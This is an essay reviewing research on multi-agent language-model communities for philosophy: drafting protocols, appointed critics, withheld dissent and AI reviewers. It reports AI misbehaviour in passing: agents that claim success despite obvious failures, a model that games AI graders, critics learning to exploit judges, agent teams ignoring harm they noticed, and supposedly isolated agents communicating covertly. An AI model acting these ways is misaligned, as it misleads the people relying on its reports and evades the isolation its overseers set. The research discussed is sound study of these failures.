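Some models represent arguments directly. Work by Borg and colleagues, as summarized by Zollman, represents some claims as attacks on others. Whether communication helps in that work depends partly on whether agents will pass on arguments against their own current position. In a model by Mäs and Flache, agents hold reasons for and against a view, and a tendency to talk to like-minded agents is enough to polarize them. So what members send matters as well as who receives it. A designer could require each school to publish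 the best objection it knows to its own position.

### Sealed first drafts

The simplest protocol is to have all participants write a first draft before they read anyone else's. Organizers of human groups call a version of this the nominal group technique. They developed it because people who brainstorm together tend to produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone. One reason is that it is hard to think of an idea while listening to someone else's. Language models don't have that difficulty, but the first draft a model reads can still set the direction for the one it writes.

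*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested sealed drafts with groups of three copies of DeepSeek-V3. For each of 20 machine learning topics, 50 separate groups each wrote one research proposal. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct proposals in a set. The score is 1 if all 50 proposals are identical and 50 if they have nothing in common.

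Sealed drafting made the early discussion more varied than the default format did, but the advantage did not clearly last. When the members played senior researchers, the final proposals scored 2.67 after sealed drafts and 3.13 after open discussion, in which members spoke in turn and saw everything. When they played first-year doctoral students, the scores were almost equal (2.20 and 2.24). Groups of GPT-5.1 did better with sealed drafts (2.53) than in the default format (1.66), but worse than in open discussion (2.82).

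One explanation is that members who draft alone all start from their shared prior, so merging their drafts leads back to it, whereas discussion can move away from it. But the formats also differed in other ways, since the group's leader sat out the middle rounds after sealed drafting. The scores also compare proposals from different groups, so they don't show whether members within a group still disagreed.

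Sealed drafts are worth having in any case because they record what members thought before they influenced one another, which is what Shu advised checkers to examine.

### Schools that seldom meet

A designer can also divide the community into schools that work separately and meet occasionally. The best evidence for this design comes from studying people. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six developed technologies in stages, and careless early choices closed off later possibilities. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Teams split into partly separate groups were much more likely to succeed, because the groups followed different paths and then combined their discoveries. A philosophical school might similarly benefit from time to improve the crude first version of its theory before a rival refutes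 it.

The schools do have to meet. Angere and Olsson (2016) point out that when groups divide a large question into parts, nobody can answer it until the groups pool their results. In a model by Fazelpour and Steel that Wu and O'Connor discuss, moderate distrust between two groups improved learning, but very high distrust harmed it because too little information passed between them.

Contact can also run in one direction. In a variant of the bandit model, Wu found that a small group that reads everyone's results without sharing its own is more likely to reach the truth. The others receive less evidence, so they spend longer testing unpromising options, and the secretive group learns from their tests. A designer might have one small school read all the others and publish nothing until the end, though in the model only the secretive group benefits.

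The evidence from language models concerns a weaker form of separation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also tested subgroups whose members could read only one another, but it reshuffled the members at random every round, so no lasting schools could form. By a language model's ratings of each contribution, these groups kept up more criticism than the others in the second half of the discussion. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, though that comparison also changed the members' personas.

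Designers should also check that separated agents are actually isolated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another.

### Sparse networks

In a ring, the designer fixes in advance whom each member hears. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made this depend on what the members wrote. They gave each of five copies a permanent thinking style, such as logical, emotional or analogical. In each round, a program converted the members' texts into vectors and showed each member only the two texts furthest from its own.

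They compared this with ordinary debate on four kinds of creative task, running each method 15 times per question. On argumentative essays by Qwen3-8B, the Vendi score was 1.52 for a single model, 1.47 after ordinary debate and 2.24 with their method. A larger model also scored the new essays slightly higher for quality, at 82.8 against 80.6. On scientific ideas, the Vendi score rose from 2.47 to 3.04, but quality fell from 74.0 to 71.5. These figures reflect the combined effect of the thinking styles and the reading rule.

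The reading rule should help a lone dissenter. If four members out of five define knowledge as justified true belief and the fifth has found the ten-coins counterexample, the fifth's text should be among the most distant for all the others, so all four will read it. In a ring, only two would. None of the four would see that they outnumber the dissenter four to one. The rule's weak point is its measure of distance. Two Kantians who write in different styles may be further apart than a Kantian and a critic who use the same vocabulary, and the program would then show each Kantian the other's text instead of the critic's.

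### Flat and ranked groups

A group with a leader is an uneven network, because everyone reads the leader closely. Bala and Goyal showed that an endless line of researchers who hear only their immediate neighbours is certain to find the better method, but loses this guarantee if everyone can also hear a small "royal family". Zollman concluded from his simulations that the harm comes from the number of connections, not from having somebody at the centre. But unequal connections do harm accuracy in models where people simply average their neighbours' opinions, because the group gives too much weight to its best-connected members' first guesses. According to Zollman, two experiments on people found this bias. The bias helps only if the best-connected members are also the most reliable, which is hard to establish in philosophy.

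In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of agents with a senior leader scored 2.29 for variety, while flat groups of agents playing first-year doctoral students scored 2.76. Collaborators opened turns with phrases of agreement such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61 percent of the leader-led sessions, and with disagreement in fewer than 1 percent. Seniority alone did not cause the lower variety, since in groups of equals, agents playing senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals (3.02) than those playing juniors (2.89). Judged quality differed little between leader-led and flat groups, although the same model wrote and judged the proposals.

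In the same study, mixing models from different companies seemed to help ranked groups but not flat ones. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the study compared mixed models on 5 topics with a single model on 20. Only the largest gain, in groups of experts from different fields, is clearly more than chance. A larger test of flat groups compared mixed and single models on the same 20 topics. Variety was higher with mixed models on 19 of them and rose from 2.75 to 3.40 overall, so mixing models probably helps flat groups too.

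### Changing an answer only for a named ground

The last protocol lets all members read one another but limits the reasons for which they can change their answers. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tested it on about a thousand medical exam questions, with three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B as the members. Each member had to support every claim with a named ground, such as a disease mechanism or a clinical guideline. In the debate round, members had to agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others, and to name a ground for any disagreement. A member could change its answer only if it saw a more compelling ground or found a factual error in its own reasoning.

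After ordinary debate, run for comparison, the share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4 to 15.2 percent on one set and from 5.6 to 14.2 percent on the other. Most other experiments found that debate brings members together, but here they may have split among three different answers, or some may have stopped giving usable ones. With named grounds, only 0.4 percent of the first set lacked a majority after the debate.

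Members that agreed on an answer also gave more similar reasons under the new rule, while ordinary debate made their reasons less similar. Ordinary debate left accuracy almost unchanged. With named grounds, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on both sets, though this difference could be due to chance.

For philosophers, more similar reasons could be a bad sign. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered cases in which the members' reasoning matched least. After ordinary debate, members had reached the answer by different but compatible routes in 23 of these cases on one set and 18 on the other. With named grounds, there were none. Wang and Yang count this as the removal of a serious failure, but in philosophy several independent arguments for a conclusion are usually better than one, and a rule that reduces them to a single shared argument has caused a kind of diversity collapse. The rule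 did expose conflicts, however. Cases in which members relied on contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on one set and from 1 to 15 on the other.

A philosophical version would need its own list of acceptable grounds, perhaps a counterexample, an invalid step, or an ambiguous word. A defender of justified true belief could then give it up by citing the ten coins, but not by citing the opinion of the other four members. The rule suits trade-offs less well, because someone deciding whether to keep a principle or the intuition about the footbridge usually knows all the grounds already and changes their mind by weighing them differently, which the rule would forbid. Members can also cite a ground that didn't cause the change, since Batra and colleagues found that models often write their explanation for a change after making it. To catch this, the designer could rerun the round without the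 cited ground and see whether the member still changes its answer.

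## Appointing critics

Limits on who hears whom can protect a member that has found an objection, but they don't help if nobody has looked for one. If every member of a community defines knowledge as justified true belief, the designer may have to assign somebody to attack the definition. The Catholic Church created a similar role in 1587. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes how one official argued for making a candidate a saint and the devil's advocate argued against it, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The Church listened to his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

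### The critic's job

To appoint a critic, the designer first chooses a member, and it may matter whether that member already doubts the position. The designer then picks a specific target, because a critic told only to criticize a paper can remark on anything in it, whereas one told to attack the step from the second premise to the conclusion has to address the argument. Next, the designer defines success, which could mean that the author concedes, that a judge finds the objection sound, or that the objection still stands after the author has replied. Someone other than the critic and the author should apply this definition. Finally, the designer should require the author to respond by changing the argument, giving up the conclusion, or explaining exactly where the objection goes wrong.

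Designers can organize the job in several ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed devil's advocate | One member attacks every paper | The critic can learn from its past objections | Others learn to discount it, and every paper faces the same blind spots |
| Rotating critics | A different member takes the job each round | Nobody gets a reputation for being contrary | Each critic can make a token effort and pass the job on |
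| Paired advocates | Two members argue opposite sides before a judge | Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes | The more persuasive side wins, and a third view gets no hearing |
| Rewarded critics | A critic scores when its objection survives a reply | Critics look for objections that are hard to answer | Critics learn to produce whatever impresses the judge |

The critic's reward could be a training signal that changes its weights, or just more space for its later work. Only the training signal makes the critic better at its job, but it also makes the critic better at exploiting a poor judge.

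### Three attacks on average utilitarianism

Suppose the critic receives a short paper comparing two theories about populations. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by welfare per person. The author points out that, on the total view, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it, so the author concludes that the average view is the better theory. A footnote specifies that the average covers the whole lives of everyone who ever exists.

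A useful objection to the average view starts with 100 people, each with a welfare of 10. Adding one person with a terrible life, at −10, lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people with good lives, at 5 each, lowers it to 7.5. The average view therefore implies that creating the one terrible life is better than creating the hundred good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion doesn't make the theory better if this implication is just as bad. The author could still argue that the sadistic conclusion is easier to accept, but the paper doesn't, so its argument is missing a premise. A judge can check the arithmetic and the missing premise, but not which conclusion is worse.

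A token objection would be that nobody can measure welfare precisely enough to average it. That may be true, but adding up welfare requires the same measurements, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the total view.

A misleading objection would be that the average view recommends killing everyone whose life is worse than average, because the average would then rise. The objection is vivid and familiar, but the footnote rules it out. Suppose two people would have lifetime welfare of 80 and 40, an average of 60. Killing the second person when their life has contained only 20 lowers the average to 50. The objection works against a theory that averages over the people alive at a given moment, which isn't the author's theory. An agreeable author might still concede and give up the average view for a bad reason.

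Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, offer a way to score such objections. Experts rate how central the attacked point is to the position, how successfully the objection attacks it (its strength), how correct and clear the objection is, and how much of it is "dead weight". When scoring models' ratings, the researchers multiply centrality by strength, because raters sometimes differ on whether a fault should lower one or the other. A reward for critics could use the same product. If the reward depended only on surviving a reply, the complaint about measurement would score highly, since it is true and the author can't refute it.

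### Objections written by models

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 objections that Cooper and colleagues rated, and their objections were disproportionately weak. The researchers deliberately included some model-written objections that their automated judges disagreed about or had overrated, so the result doesn't show how good a typical one is. The raters didn't see who had written what, though they could often tell.

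One of their examples shows how a bad objection can get a high score from a judge. The target is a joke argument that derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what somebody believes, and a person with no moral views could accept it. Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critic points out that the moral claim comes in with the second premise, because anyone who says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true has endorsed her moral beliefs. The experts gave that objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, however, gave the first objection 0.9 for strength, so a critic judged by that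 model would have been rewarded for it.

Models have improved at this since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, expanded the collection to 1,461 objections and made agreement with the experts' ratings the largest part of an index of how well models reason about questions that have no answer key. The best model as of August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is about 91. In the paper's method for grading new objections, one model writes an objection to a position, and a second grades it after reading the scoring rules and the experts' ratings of earlier objections to the same position. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report that these grades are fairly accurate, so a designer could use them to reward critics without a human expert reading every objection.

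But such a judge may be best at catching the least dangerous failures. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that fine-tuning a model on expert ratings mostly improved its ability to pick out low-quality objections, many of them written by models. That would help against token objections, but clever sophistry is harder to catch, and a critic trained against the judge would learn to produce the kind that the judge misses. In mathematics, critiques can instead be judged by whether they lead to correct solutions, as in *RealCritic* (2025). The nearest equivalent in philosophy is to ask whether the revised paper is better, which again requires a judge.

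A critic who has to object to every paper will also object to the sound ones. The designer can reduce these forced objections by letting critics report that they found nothing serious, provided they list the objections they tried. A later reader can then see whether the critics looked for counterexamples like Gettier's ten coins case.

### When people played the part

Nemeth had long doubted that a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter, and began testing this in 1998. People sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. The experimenters had written the messages each participant received in advance. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum as a sincere opinion. In others, the same arguments came from a member the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate, and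 in the rest nobody dissented. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, separated a critic's beliefs from her role. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting comments from a fixed script. In one condition, the accomplice was an ordinary member who disagreed. In three others, the experimenter had openly asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with what she was arguing, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.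 Only the ordinary dissenter led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. Asking her to play devil's advocate removed this benefit even when the group knew that she believed what she was arguing.

Devil's advocates did better in the older management experiments. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), middle managers made strategic decisions in groups that sought consensus, used a devil's advocate, or used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a rival plan. Both kinds of criticism led to better decisions than consensus did and made members re-examine their assumptions more, but members were less willing to accept their group's decision. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*,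 found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than their best individual member would have made alone, while consensus groups did no better than their average member.

It isn't clear that the critic also needs a rival plan. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or started from an expert's plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compares the two methods in 25 groups and reports that a devil's advocate led to better assumptions but slower planning.

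These results mostly fit together, because the management researchers compared devil's advocates with having no critic, while Nemeth compared them with real dissenters. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both devil's advocates and real disagreement on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) likewise concluded that a devil's advocate reduces this bias, but less than real disagreement does.

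Nemeth's experiments also didn't test whether an appointed critic can find good objections, which a simulated community needs its critics to do. The accomplice's objections came from a script, and nobody measured whether the participants' thoughts were correct. If a devil's advocate had come up with the ten-coins case in 1957, it would have refuted the definition of knowledge even if he had presented it insincerely. The philosopher Agnes Callard defends devil's advocacy on other grounds, which also don't require the critic to be sincere. In a passage quoted in *Devil's Advocate's Advocate* (2019), she argues that it adds rigour to a group's inquiry by containing a predictable enthusiasm for one side.

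### Can a model's dissent be authentic?

Every member of a simulated community is in one sense playing a part, since the Kantian is prompted to defend a position much as the critic is assigned to object. In explaining her results, Nemeth says that people treat a role-player differently partly because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position. This suggests a narrower idea of authenticity, in which dissent is authentic enough if the member would disagree without the assignment and would stop disagreeing after a good reply. A designer can test both conditions without deciding whether models have beliefs. To test the first, the designer removes the instruction and asks the member in private what it concludes. To test the second, the designer gives the critic a successful reply, such as the footnote about whole lives, and checks whether it withdraws the objection.

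Different training could help a critic pass the first test. A model trained only on texts from 1913 or earlier may object to a modern assumption because it never learned to take that assumption for granted. The designer could also poll members in private and ask those who already disagree to speak. The 2001 experiment suggests that the designer should let them speak as ordinary dissenters, without introducing them as devil's advocates.

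It is harder to give a critic lasting commitments. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers found models bland and servile. They could easily talk a model into contradicting itself, and it would then apologize without seeming to understand the mistake. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of memory, beliefs and consistency. A designer can give a critic a permanent record of its positions, and Qian's newer models did stick to their earlier answers when they could see them. But if the critic never gives up an objection, others have no more reason to argue with it than with someone playing a part. It would be better for the critic to state at the start what kind of reply would satisfy it.

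The difference in Nemeth's experiments lay in the audience rather than the critic, because listeners reacted differently to the same words. A designer could test whether an audience of models would do the same by showing its members one script under different labels. The models in Batra and colleagues' debates were sensitive to how a source was described, so the label may well matter. But hiding the label may not be enough, since Qian's secret opponents changed hardly any minds.

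### Dissent that members keep to themselves

Sometimes a community already has a dissenter who doesn't speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled what happens when nearly everyone is wrong and a few members are right. Let c be the withholding rate, the chance that a member who privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer in public. Let a be the chance that such a member then adopts that answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which members who state their own view and see others dissent move towards the right answer. In each round, the number of members who are right is multiplied by about

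1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This is greater than 1 only when c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate is about 55 percent. The correct minority grows by 16 percent a round if members withhold their dissent 40 percent of the time, and shrinks by 17 percent if they withhold it 70 percent of the time. If γ is negative, because seeing dissent does more harm than good, speaking up can't make the correct minority grow. This would happen in a community whose critics are mostly sophists.

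Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models, usually in groups of five copies. In the main task, the copies acted as a hiring panel. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while the members' private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, members published a recommendation and could reveal one note, and the researchers also asked them separately for their private answer. Some panels received an instruction to be honest, which included the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Others were told to value cohesion and avoid friction, and some received neither instruction.

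Members withheld dissent least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a group's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three other sets of questions. In a follow-up, forcing members to withhold all dissent almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them to voice it helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models tested already gave the same answers in public as in private.

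Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld less but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. Reasoning models also tended to reveal notes that supported their own recommendation. This is a reason to ask members for evidence against their own view, since an instruction to be candid won't bring out evidence they have chosen not to mention.

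The measure of withholding is imperfect because it would also count a member who had disagreed with the majority but was persuaded by a newly revealed note. The panel also exchanged only recommendations and notes, with no room for arguments. Still, an honesty instruction is easy to add, and it may let one dissenter encourage others. Nemeth, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenge frees other people even when the challenger is wrong. But if every copy privately accepts the same mistaken definition, there is no dissent to express, and the designer needs an appointed critic or a different model.

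### Responsibility for the whole argument

A community of critics can miss a problem if each of them thinks it is somebody else's. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this in teams of Claude models that wrote software. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep average costs below a limit, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

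Srinivasan and colleagues tried having programmers review one another's work, giving each a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements.

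The teams' main problem on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm they often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. A single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well on the news task.

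A philosophical community could have the same problem. One member checks the logic of the paper on average utilitarianism, another checks its account of Parfit, and a third checks the arithmetic. All three approve, and nobody asks whether avoiding the repugnant conclusion is enough to make a theory better. A named member should be responsible for that question. Unlike a devil's advocate, who only has to raise an objection, this member also has to make sure somebody deals with it.

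The comparison is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues wanted teams to behave as well as a single agent, while a simulated community is supposed to catch mistakes a single philosopher would miss. A lead with the power to rewrite everyone's work could also impose its own blind spots on every school. It would be safer to let the lead keep an objection open but leave the rewriting to the author.

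Authors also need watching, because they can reply to an objection without addressing it. Some of the philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed complained that models made convincing-looking corrections that didn't fix the problem. The utilitarian paper's author might thank the critic, add that "some find the theory's implications for new lives counterintuitive", and leave the conclusion unchanged. To catch this, the responsible member could give the revised paper and the original objection to someone who hasn't seen the author's reply, and ask whether the objection still applies. Counting revisions would be a worse test, because it would also reward an author who gave up the average view in response to the objection about killing people.

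## How well language models judge papers

In a simulated community, language models would also act as the reviewers, who decide such things as whether a revised paper has answered an objection. Their verdicts could determine which papers later members read, so the designer needs to know whether language models can tell good work from bad.

### Four ways to test a reviewer

Researchers usually measure a model's judgment by how often it agrees with experts. That figure means little until one knows how often the experts agree with one another. Suppose that one of two papers really is better, that two experts each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

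p² + (1 − p)².

By this formula, experts who agree on 77 percent of pairs are each right about 87 percent of the time. Experts who agree on 53 percent are each right only about 62 percent of the time, so a model that disagrees with one of them may well be correct.

Both assumptions are doubtful in philosophy. Two papers may have merits that nobody can rank, and philosophers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. In 1960, two epistemologists refereeing a paper that defined knowledge as justified true belief would probably both have accepted the definition, and a model that matched them would have got a perfect score.

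Planting errors avoids this reliance on expert opinion. An experimenter could take the paper on average utilitarianism, change the meaning of "average" halfway through, and see whether the reviewer notices. The reviewer also has to read untouched papers, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every planted error. If one paper in five is flawed, and the reviewer flags 80 percent of the flawed papers and 30 percent of the sound ones, then 60 percent of the papers it flags are sound. In philosophy, it is easy to plant an invalid step but hard to plant a bad trade-off, since people disagree about which trade-offs are bad. Nobody can plant an assumption that nobody has noticed, like the one Gettier exposed in the definition of knowledge.

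One can also compare a reviewer's verdicts with how the field later treats the work. *TastyBench* does this using how quickly papers gather citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well groups of language model agents anticipate the research that a human community goes on to do. It doesn't claim that matching the community means doing better research, since the community may have neglected a good idea. But experts who didn't know the source judged the agents' non-matching proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than non-matching human papers.

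Later philosophers' assessment of a paper is a weaker guide to its quality than later assessment is in experimental fields, because it can take decades and no experiment can show that a fashionable view is wrong. In a simulated community, it may also be circular, because if the later members are copies of the reviewer, the reviewer's own opinion of a paper can be used to predict theirs.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

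The most informative recent test comes from AI safety, where researchers often have to judge work whose conclusions they cannot check. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

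Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion did not raise the overall figure, but when a researcher felt very confident afterward, the researchers in the other pair agreed with them 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer on 77 percent of them.

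Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 percent, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. None of the other 18 models clearly beat guessing. Even the best score could be luck, because if 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the most successful would reach 60 percent about half the time. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it did more reasoning, and from 46 to 58 percent when it had to score the proposals one at a time. But both results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

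A model can be very good at solving problems and still have poor judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at understanding what the user wanted, and very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. In a simulated community, such a model could be a poor reviewer and, as an author, very good at getting its papers past the other reviewers.

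In the test of research proposals, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers. Giving the models examples of earlier judgments helped only some of them. Their explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

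Mistakes in the experts' answers explain little of the gap. By the formula above, if the experts are right 87 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently of the model, a model that agrees with them on 60 percent of pairs is right on about 64 percent. A more serious worry is that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

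The recorded discussions also show why experts disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one expert had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a colleague can fix these problems. But 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about empirical matters, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Disagreements about weights resemble the trade-offs that philosophers fail to settle, and a simulated community would have no obvious way to settle them either.

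Models seem to have better judgment about experiments. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also mention analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at judging which experiments to run. An AI system doing experiments finds out fairly soon whether it chose well, while a philosopher who chooses an unpromising question may never find out.

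### Judging philosophical objections

Nobody appears to have tested how well language models referee whole philosophy papers, whether against journals' decisions or experts' reports. The closest evidence is the rated objections from Cooper and colleagues.

One test by Cooper and colleagues checks whether a model ranks objections to the same argument in the same order as the main expert did. Each mistake counts in proportion to the difference between the expert's scores. Random ranking gave an average error of 0.173, while GPT-5, the best model in the first round of tests, had an average error of 0.080. On a second measure, which also covers the detailed ratings, GPT-5 was about 30 to 50 percent further from the main expert than three other experts were. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this reasoning is trained mostly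 on mathematics and programming and doesn't carry over.

Models have improved since then. According to Cooper and colleagues, scores on their index of conceptual reasoning have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. In August 2026, they loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on the rated objections about a year later. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, yet it was one of the 18 models that did not clearly beat guessing on the research proposals. This is probably because the text given to the model includes both the objection and its target, while the value of a proposal depends on how the research would turn out and how much the answer matters. A philosophy referee has to make both kinds of judgment. A model may be able to recognize that the objection about killing people misses the author's version of average utilitarianism, but not to judge whether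 the paper is worth reading.

The evidence from the rated objections has two weaknesses. Emery Cooper rated almost all of them, so a high score mostly measures a model's agreement with one person. The collection also includes long objections by the researchers, which are almost always strong, and objections by models, which are often weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognizing whether a researcher or a model wrote each objection.

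Between four and six experts independently rated a random set of about 50 objections and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings. Encouragingly, almost all of the large disagreements shrank, and only three remained large. In one case the raters came to agree about an objection's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, which referees in a community of rival schools would also need to do.

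They usually found it hardest to settle how to interpret the texts, including how much background to assume. One argument in the collection, for example, holds that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic objects from a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so the choice did not make that child worse off. This objection is fairly strong taken alone, but a rater who also considers the well-known problems with person-affecting views will give it a lower score. Human referees also have to decide how much background to assume, and they share a rough sense of what every reader in the field already knows. The designer of a simulated community could give its reviewers an explicit list of the literature to assume.

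### AI reviewers at conferences

Computer science conferences have begun to use AI reviewers, though mostly in a supporting role. At ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, a language model commented on about 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews. It pointed out vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones, but the AI review gave no score or recommendation on acceptance. Trials like these can show whether people find a model's comments useful, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model could decide which papers to accept.

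Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference, required AI systems as first authors and used both human and AI reviewers. Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have six language model agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research, and the fourth produced a paper that the conference accepted. Across all four, the agents tended to report success despite obvious failures and showed weak judgment in designing experiments.

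The organizers can't estimate how often the reviewers were right from one accepted paper. They would need to know how many bad papers were accepted and how many good ones were rejected. The agents' habit of declaring success is more worrying because, if the same kind of model writes and reviews a paper, the reviewer may be just as ready to believe that the work succeeded.

### Style, leniency and invented results

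*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that language models tend to score their own writing higher than text by others that humans consider equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing. In a community of identical copies, it would raise every paper's score and might do little harm. It would do more harm in a mixed community. If nine members run on one model and the tenth on another, the tenth is the most likely to notice a mistake the others share, but the other nine would be biased against its style when reviewing its papers.

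Reviewers can also be too generous. Claude Opus 4 gave a high score to the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, calling it "focused" and "devastating". Experts gave the objections in the collection an average overall score of a little over 0.3. Only a few leading models came closer to the experts' scores, measured by average squared error, than a judge that gave every objection that average. A model can do poorly on this measure even if it ranks the objections correctly, because its scores may be too generous, too harsh or too extreme. The designer can correct for generosity by accepting the highest-scoring tenth of papers instead of every paper above a fixed score, but this rule accepts a tenth of the papers even when all of them are bad.

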